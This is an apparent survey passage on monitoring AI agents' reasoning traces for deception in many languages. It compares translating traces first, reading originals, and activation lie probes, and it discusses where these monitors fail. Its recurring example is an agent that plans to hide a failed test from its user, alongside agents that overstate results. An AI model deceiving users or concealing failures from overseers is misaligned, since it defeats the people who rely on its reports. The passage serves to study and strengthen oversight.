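Assuming that recall on sound translations would match recall with the English request, the break-even ratio in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test was essentially 1 for the frontier guards. For the small guard, Nemotron Nano 9B, it was 0.92 in French and 0.86 in Amharic. On these figures, translating first could help Nemotron in Amharic if the translator preserved the evidence in more than 86% of cases, but a frontier guard would gain nothing. The ratio could be lower for traces written entirely in Amharic.

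Larger models are usually better at judging other languages directly, but training can substitute for size. When Joshi and colleagues used general models as guards on their multilingual prompts, F1 rose from 78.1% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 84.6% for one with 405 billion. CultureGuard scored 85.2% with 8 billion. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved consistency across languages in a study by Fu and Liu, cited in the survey of model judges. Agreement between judgments across 25 languages averaged a kappa of only about 0.3.

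The effect of language is harder to predict. Guards and judges tend to do worst in low-resource languages, as small guards did in Amharic and the institutes' judges did in Telugu. Yet Japanese had the most disagreement in the chat test, and Kiswahili was among the best languages in that test but among the worst in the agent test. The two tests used different judges, so an operator could not safely apply a figure from one monitor or task to another.

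Some tasks leave little room for disagreement in any language. Zhang and colleagues tested their own judge, GPT-5.2, by having it classify 300 responses in ten languages as safe or unsafe, and it agreed with human reviewers 93% to 97% of the time. It is often easy to tell whether a model refused a harmful request, since refusals are usually explicit. Detecting deception in a trace is more like judging an agent's transcript, where the monitor has to compare what the agent planned, did and reported. An operator would therefore need to measure recall for deception in each language, with native speakers checking the labels.

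## Translating first compared with reading the original

Researchers have compared translating first with reading the original on the same product reviews, news, legal documents and toxic comments. Nobody appears to have done so for deceptive reasoning traces. In these comparisons, translating first often works better, but usually because the English classifier is much better than any available for the original language.

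### Gains from a stronger English model

*Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* compared the two routes on six tasks. For the direct route, the researchers trained XLM-R, a multilingual model, on English examples and tested it in other languages. They also tried translating its training examples into those languages. For the translation route, they translated the test texts into English with NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, and gave the translations to English-only models. The table gives accuracy, with the best English model in the last column.

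| Task | Direct, English training | Direct, translated training | Translate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another or contradict it? | 80.1% | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 87.1% | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| How many stars did a reviewer give? | 60.6% | 60.8% | 59.2% |
| Which cause or effect is more plausible? | 69.1% | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Which ending fits a short story? | 84.6% | 86.7% | 93.8% |
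| School exam questions | 36.0% | 35.2% | 46.0% |

These gains came from switching to a better English-only model, not from translation alone. XLM-R averaged 68.8% accuracy on the translated texts, slightly below its 69.6% on the originals. The gains were largest on tasks that need common sense or general knowledge. Guessing a star rating needs little of either, so the noise from translation outweighed any benefit. A monitor that is already a large multilingual model would gain less from translation, because the operator would be giving the English text to the same model.

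The first task in the table is the closest to monitoring, since a monitor often has to decide whether a trace contradicts what the agent told the user. But its test sentences were translated from English, and the researchers note that such text may be easier to translate than original writing.

Training the English model on imperfect translations also helped. The researchers translated English training examples into other languages and back, then added the results to the training data. On the first task, this raised one model's accuracy from 79.9% to 85.2%. An operator with labeled English traces could train a monitor the same way.

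The same round trip gives a rough estimate of how much information translation destroys:

loss per translation = (accuracy on originals − accuracy on round-trip text) / 2

The second accuracy figure comes from a model trained and tested on round-trip text, so that unfamiliar style doesn't count as lost information. If a monitor scored 90% on English traces and 84% after a round trip through Thai, the estimated loss would be three points per translation. This estimate assumes both directions do equal damage, but it requires no Thai traces. In the study, the loss was worst on science questions, which had technical terms and answer options with too little context to translate well. Reasoning traces also often contain technical terms and passages with too little context.

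*T3L* (Jauregi Unanue, Haffari and Piccardi, 2023) compared the two routes more evenly by building both on the same multilingual model, mBART. With no labeled examples in the test languages, translating first raised average accuracy from 63.0% to 67.4% on the sentence-contradiction task and from 66.8% to 75.8% on sorting news articles. On the contradiction task, accuracy rose 16 points for Thai, did not improve for Swahili, and fell about two points for Greek, which mBART did not cover. On the news task, accuracy fell six points for Japanese.

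The advantage of translating first on news nearly disappeared once the researchers trained both systems on 100 labeled articles per language. Translating first then averaged 82.5% and reading the original 81.7%, with reading the original ahead in Russian, Japanese and Chinese. A modest set of labeled traces in the original language could therefore help as much as a translator, at least for tasks as simple as sorting news. An ordinary translation pipeline might do worse than the one tested, which passed weighted mixtures of possible words between its two models instead of finished English sentences.

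### Toxic comments in 17 languages

*Translate, then Detect*, a September 2025 study from Meta and two universities, covers a task closer to safety monitoring. The researchers used ten collections of comments that people had labeled as toxic or harmless, in 17 languages from German to Amharic. The translators were NLLB, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of that Llama model further trained for translation. The researchers paired these translators with English toxicity classifiers and compared the best pairing with the best classifier that read the original text.

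The result depended on the direct classifier's training data. Translating first did better than classifiers trained on other kinds of text in 13 of 16 languages, but it did better than those trained on data from the same source as the test in only three of seven. The table gives the AUC for ten of the languages.

| Language | Direct, matching training data | Direct, other training data | Translate first |
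|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Amharic | 0.88 | none | 0.99 |
| Levantine Arabic | none | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Ukrainian | none | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Thai | none | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | none | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Malayalam | none | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The comparison without matching data is more relevant to reasoning traces, because no one has published a large labeled collection of deceptive traces in Thai or Ukrainian. But four of translation's 13 wins came from a group of six languages in which both routes scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Five of those six languages share a single dataset, so its labels or content may be the problem. Translation won in nine of the other ten languages, which is still a strong result.

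The comparison also favored translation, because the researchers could choose among about 20 combinations of translator and English classifier but had only one direct classifier for Thai. When they used the same multilingual classifier for both routes and chose only the translator, translation did better in 12 of 16 languages, so the extra choice does not explain most of its success.

Translation helped more in languages with more text on the web and in those with higher COMETKiwi scores for translation quality, so it tended to help least in the languages where an operator would most want it. Part of this pattern may come from the test data. The comments in Spanish, French, Italian and Turkish belong to the same family of datasets as the English classifier's training data, which could have made translation look more helpful in those languages.

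The pattern was different when a language model was the judge. Llama 3.1 8B labeled comments as toxic or harmless, and it was more accurate on translations than on originals in six of the seven low-resource languages. Across all 17 languages, translation helped it only slightly. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 handles low-resource languages poorly, so even a weak translator could help, as in the simple model. A conventional English classifier was more accurate than Llama on translated text in six of the seven low-resource languages. A stronger judge might reverse both results.

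### Translators that refuse or soften

Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused to translate toxic comments, which are the passages a monitor needs. The extra training in translation reduced refusals in every language. Annotators checked a sample of the comments that the original model had apparently refused and found that the retrained model had translated every comment in the sample.

The retrained translator also improved toxicity detection in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly well-resourced ones, but it could make detection worse in low-resource languages. An operator would have to test it in each language, because fewer refusals don't necessarily mean better monitoring.

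If the translator refuses to translate a trace, the pipeline can easily send the original to another translator or to a person, but it needs a reliable way to recognize refusals. The researchers' automatic detector was often wrong for Levantine Arabic, where only 40% of the outputs it flagged were real refusals.

It is unknown how often translators would refuse deceptive traces. A safety-trained model is unlikely to refuse to translate the Spanish agent's plan, which contains no offensive words or dangerous instructions. It might refuse a trace containing plans for a cyberattack.

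Softening is harder to notice, because the output looks like a normal translation. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) describes a method for preserving harmful expressions when translating Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, with people checking the results. It warns that implicit or context-dependent toxicity may be lost in translation. Similarly, an agent might write *Mejor no remover el asunto* ("Better not to stir up the matter") after finding a bug. If the translator wrote "Better to move on", the monitor would lose the hint that the agent was avoiding the subject.

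### Why toxicity is an imperfect stand-in for deception

Translations often keep toxic words even when they get the rest of the sentence wrong. If a translator garbles the grammar of a Spanish insult but keeps the word "idiot", a toxicity classifier will probably still flag it. The classifier may also flag "you are not an idiot", in which case losing the "not" in translation would not change the result.

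The Spanish agent's plan has no such word. "Intend", "tell" and "user" are harmless, and a reader can recognize the plan only from who intends what and what the *no* negates. Whether the agent deceives the user depends on what it tells them. A translator could therefore be good enough for toxicity detection and still lose a large share of the evidence of deception.

In other ways, toxicity is the harder test. *Translate, then Detect* lists problems such as slurs without equivalents in other languages, deliberate misspellings and cultural differences over what counts as offensive. Few of these problems arise when an agent writes plainly about failed tests. Detecting deception also takes more reasoning than spotting an insult, and reasoning tasks gained most from a strong English model in the earlier experiments. The toxicity results could therefore overstate or understate how well translating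 first works for deception, so an operator can't simply adjust them downward.

Finally, toxicity is usually visible in the text, whereas a deceptive trace may contain no evidence for a translator to preserve.

### Judges that saw both versions

A few 2026 studies gave language-model judges the same material in two languages. None used deceptive reasoning traces, but they show how much translation can change a judge's verdicts.

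Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, asked 11 models about government actions that restrict people's rights, using scenarios in eight languages. A judge scored each response from 1 (strongly reject the action) to 5 (strongly endorse it). The researchers normally translated the responses into English first. To check whether translation affected the scores, they had Gemma 3 27B score both the originals and the translations.

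The two sets of scores had similar distributions for most combinations of model and language. The exception was Zulu, where the scores for translated responses were more extreme and leaned more toward endorsing the restrictions. Samway and colleagues suspect that translation lost information, but they had no correct scores to compare with, so Gemma may also have misread the original Zulu. Even where the distributions were similar, many individual scores could have changed in ways that cancelled out. This matters because a monitor has to be right about individual traces.

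*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared judges' scores with human scores on about 12,500 machine translations, mostly involving African languages. The judges received English instructions and either the original text or an English version of it. The table gives the correlation with human scores, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship.

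| Judge | Original text | Translated into English first |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.25 |

All four judges did worse after translation, but the task was bound to favor the originals. The judges were rating translation quality, including fluency, and a second translation can repair clumsy wording or add new mistakes. Fluency is irrelevant when a monitor is looking for a plan. The result is a warning against translating when the wording itself is the evidence, as when a monitor looks for hesitation or odd phrasing.

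In the same experiment, the language of the instructions affected direct monitoring. Writing them in the language of the text raised Gemma's correlation to 0.46 and lowered Aya's to 0.22. An operator comparing the two routes should first find the best instructions for the direct monitor, because a poor prompt could make translation look better than it is.

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) suggests how much a perfect translator could improve a judge's accuracy. It tested four judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which a judge chooses the better of two answers to an instruction. GPT-4.1 Mini was right 78.8% of the time in English and 72.8% in Chinese, while a stronger DeepSeek model scored 90.5% and 87.8%. Translation that restored the full English accuracy would add six points for the weaker judge and less than three for the stronger one, but real translations would add less. DeepSeek also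 changed its verdict on 11.1% of items when the language changed, far more than the difference in accuracy suggests, because some changes fixed mistakes and others created them.

### Monitors that read internal states

An activation probe avoids the choice between the original and a translation because it doesn't read text at all. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations and estimates how likely the model is to be lying, or whatever else its developers trained it to detect. The usual form is

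P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are values learned from labeled examples, and σ is again the logistic function. If the model represents lying in much the same way in every language, a probe trained on English examples should work on a Thai trace without any translation.

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) compared probes with monitors that read the trace. They gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models and tried to predict from each trace whether the model would go on to refuse or comply. The traces could be misleading. In one, the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not answer, then answered anyway.

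For s1.1, a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe reached an F1 of 69% to 74% on three sets of requests. The best text-based method tested reached 52% on two of the sets and 65% on the third. On a smaller sample of 60 traces, the probe, trained on only 100 examples, also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. Students who had studied those examples did worse than students who had not, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the trace.

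The probe's lead was less clear for other models. It had the highest F1 for two DeepSeek distilled models, but text classifiers did better, by slight to clear margins, on a measure that considers all possible thresholds. The task also differs from detecting deception, because it involves predicting whether the model will refuse, while a monitor looking for the Spanish agent's plan only has to understand a sentence that is already written. Chan and colleagues did not test whether the probes worked across languages.

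### A lie probe in five languages

*Rift* (Petr Nyoma, June 2026) tested whether a probe trained to detect lies in English also works in other languages. Nyoma asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, about capital cities in English, Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. To produce lies, Nyoma gave the model a story in which the true answer was wrong and told it to stay in character. The probe, trained only on the English examples, separated lies from honest answers perfectly in the other four languages, with an AUC of 1.000.

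The lie prompts were longer than the honest ones, so the probe might have detected only length. To rule this out, Nyoma added meaningless filler to the honest prompts until both kinds averaged 72.9 tokens. The AUC was still 1.000 in all four languages.

The prompts differed in more than length. Every lie followed an instruction to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a plain question. The probe could have reached a perfect score by detecting the role-play, and the result would then show only that the model represents "this is a game" similarly in five languages. *Rift* acknowledges this problem for its tests across subjects. It also reports an average AUC of 0.873 within a model family when the probe trained on role-play lies and was tested on lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse, so changing the kind of lie lowered the probe's performance more than changing the language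 did.

This problem can be serious in larger models. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes did well when false answers followed the character's prompt and true answers followed an ordinary one, as in *Rift*. When both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt, one probe's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44, although a third stayed at about 0.90.

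Many of the probes had apparently learned to detect whether the model was following its instructions, which usually coincides with telling the truth. von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples in which the model's instructions called for a false answer, and it scored 0.98 in both conditions. Repeating the *Rift* experiment in each language, with true and false answers after the same role-play prompt, would show how much of its result depends on lying.

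### From staged lies to real ones

An agent that hides a failed test has not been told to lie, unlike the models in most of the examples that researchers use to train probes. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds in Llama-3.1-70B. Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected other spontaneous cases with an AUC of 0.98, while the best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.92.

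That loss is modest, but it was much larger when the probe had to name the type of deception. After training on instructed examples, the probe correctly labeled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. The Spanish agent plans an omission, so a probe trained on instructed examples might work poorly here if the operator needs to know the type of deception.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one of several kinds of false statement also detected the others well, but failed to detect sycophantic lies in Llama-3.3-70B. This gap was smaller in versions of the models without chat training. A probe that is very good at detecting false statements about capital cities might therefore miss an agent that overstates its results to please a client.

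None of these later studies tested transfer between languages, and related evidence is mixed. *More Capable, Less Faithful* found that models' internal estimates of whether a mathematics problem had a solution were sharper in their dominant language, which suggests that probes could be less accurate in other languages. However, *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) found that detectors of made-up answers stayed fairly stable in languages such as Bengali and Urdu, even where the models answered far fewer questions correctly. Its explanation is that a detector chooses between only two labels, while a model writing an answer chooses among thousands of possible tokens at every step. *Rift* covered only languages with plenty of training data, so it doesn't show which result would hold for Swahili or Telugu.

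### The access that probes require

A probe needs the activations of the model that wrote the trace. A developer can collect them from its own models, and anyone can collect them from an open model they run. A company that uses a closed model through an online service usually receives only text, so it can translate a trace or read the original but can't run a probe. An auditor who receives saved traces can't run one either, unless the developer also saved the activations or the auditor can rerun the text through the same model.

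Each model also needs its own probe, because activations from different models aren't directly comparable. *Rift* tried to solve this by representing each activation as its similarities to the activations for 48 standard prompts. Probes then transferred between three small models with an average AUC of 0.933, but several transfers collapsed when Nyoma matched the prompt lengths. An operator will probably have to collect new labeled examples and retrain the probe whenever the model changes.

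Running a probe takes very little compute compared with translating a trace of tens of thousands of tokens, so an operator with access to the model's activations could check every trace in every language. But the probe outputs only a number. If it flags a Thai trace, a reviewer who doesn't read Thai will still need a translation to find out what the model was planning.
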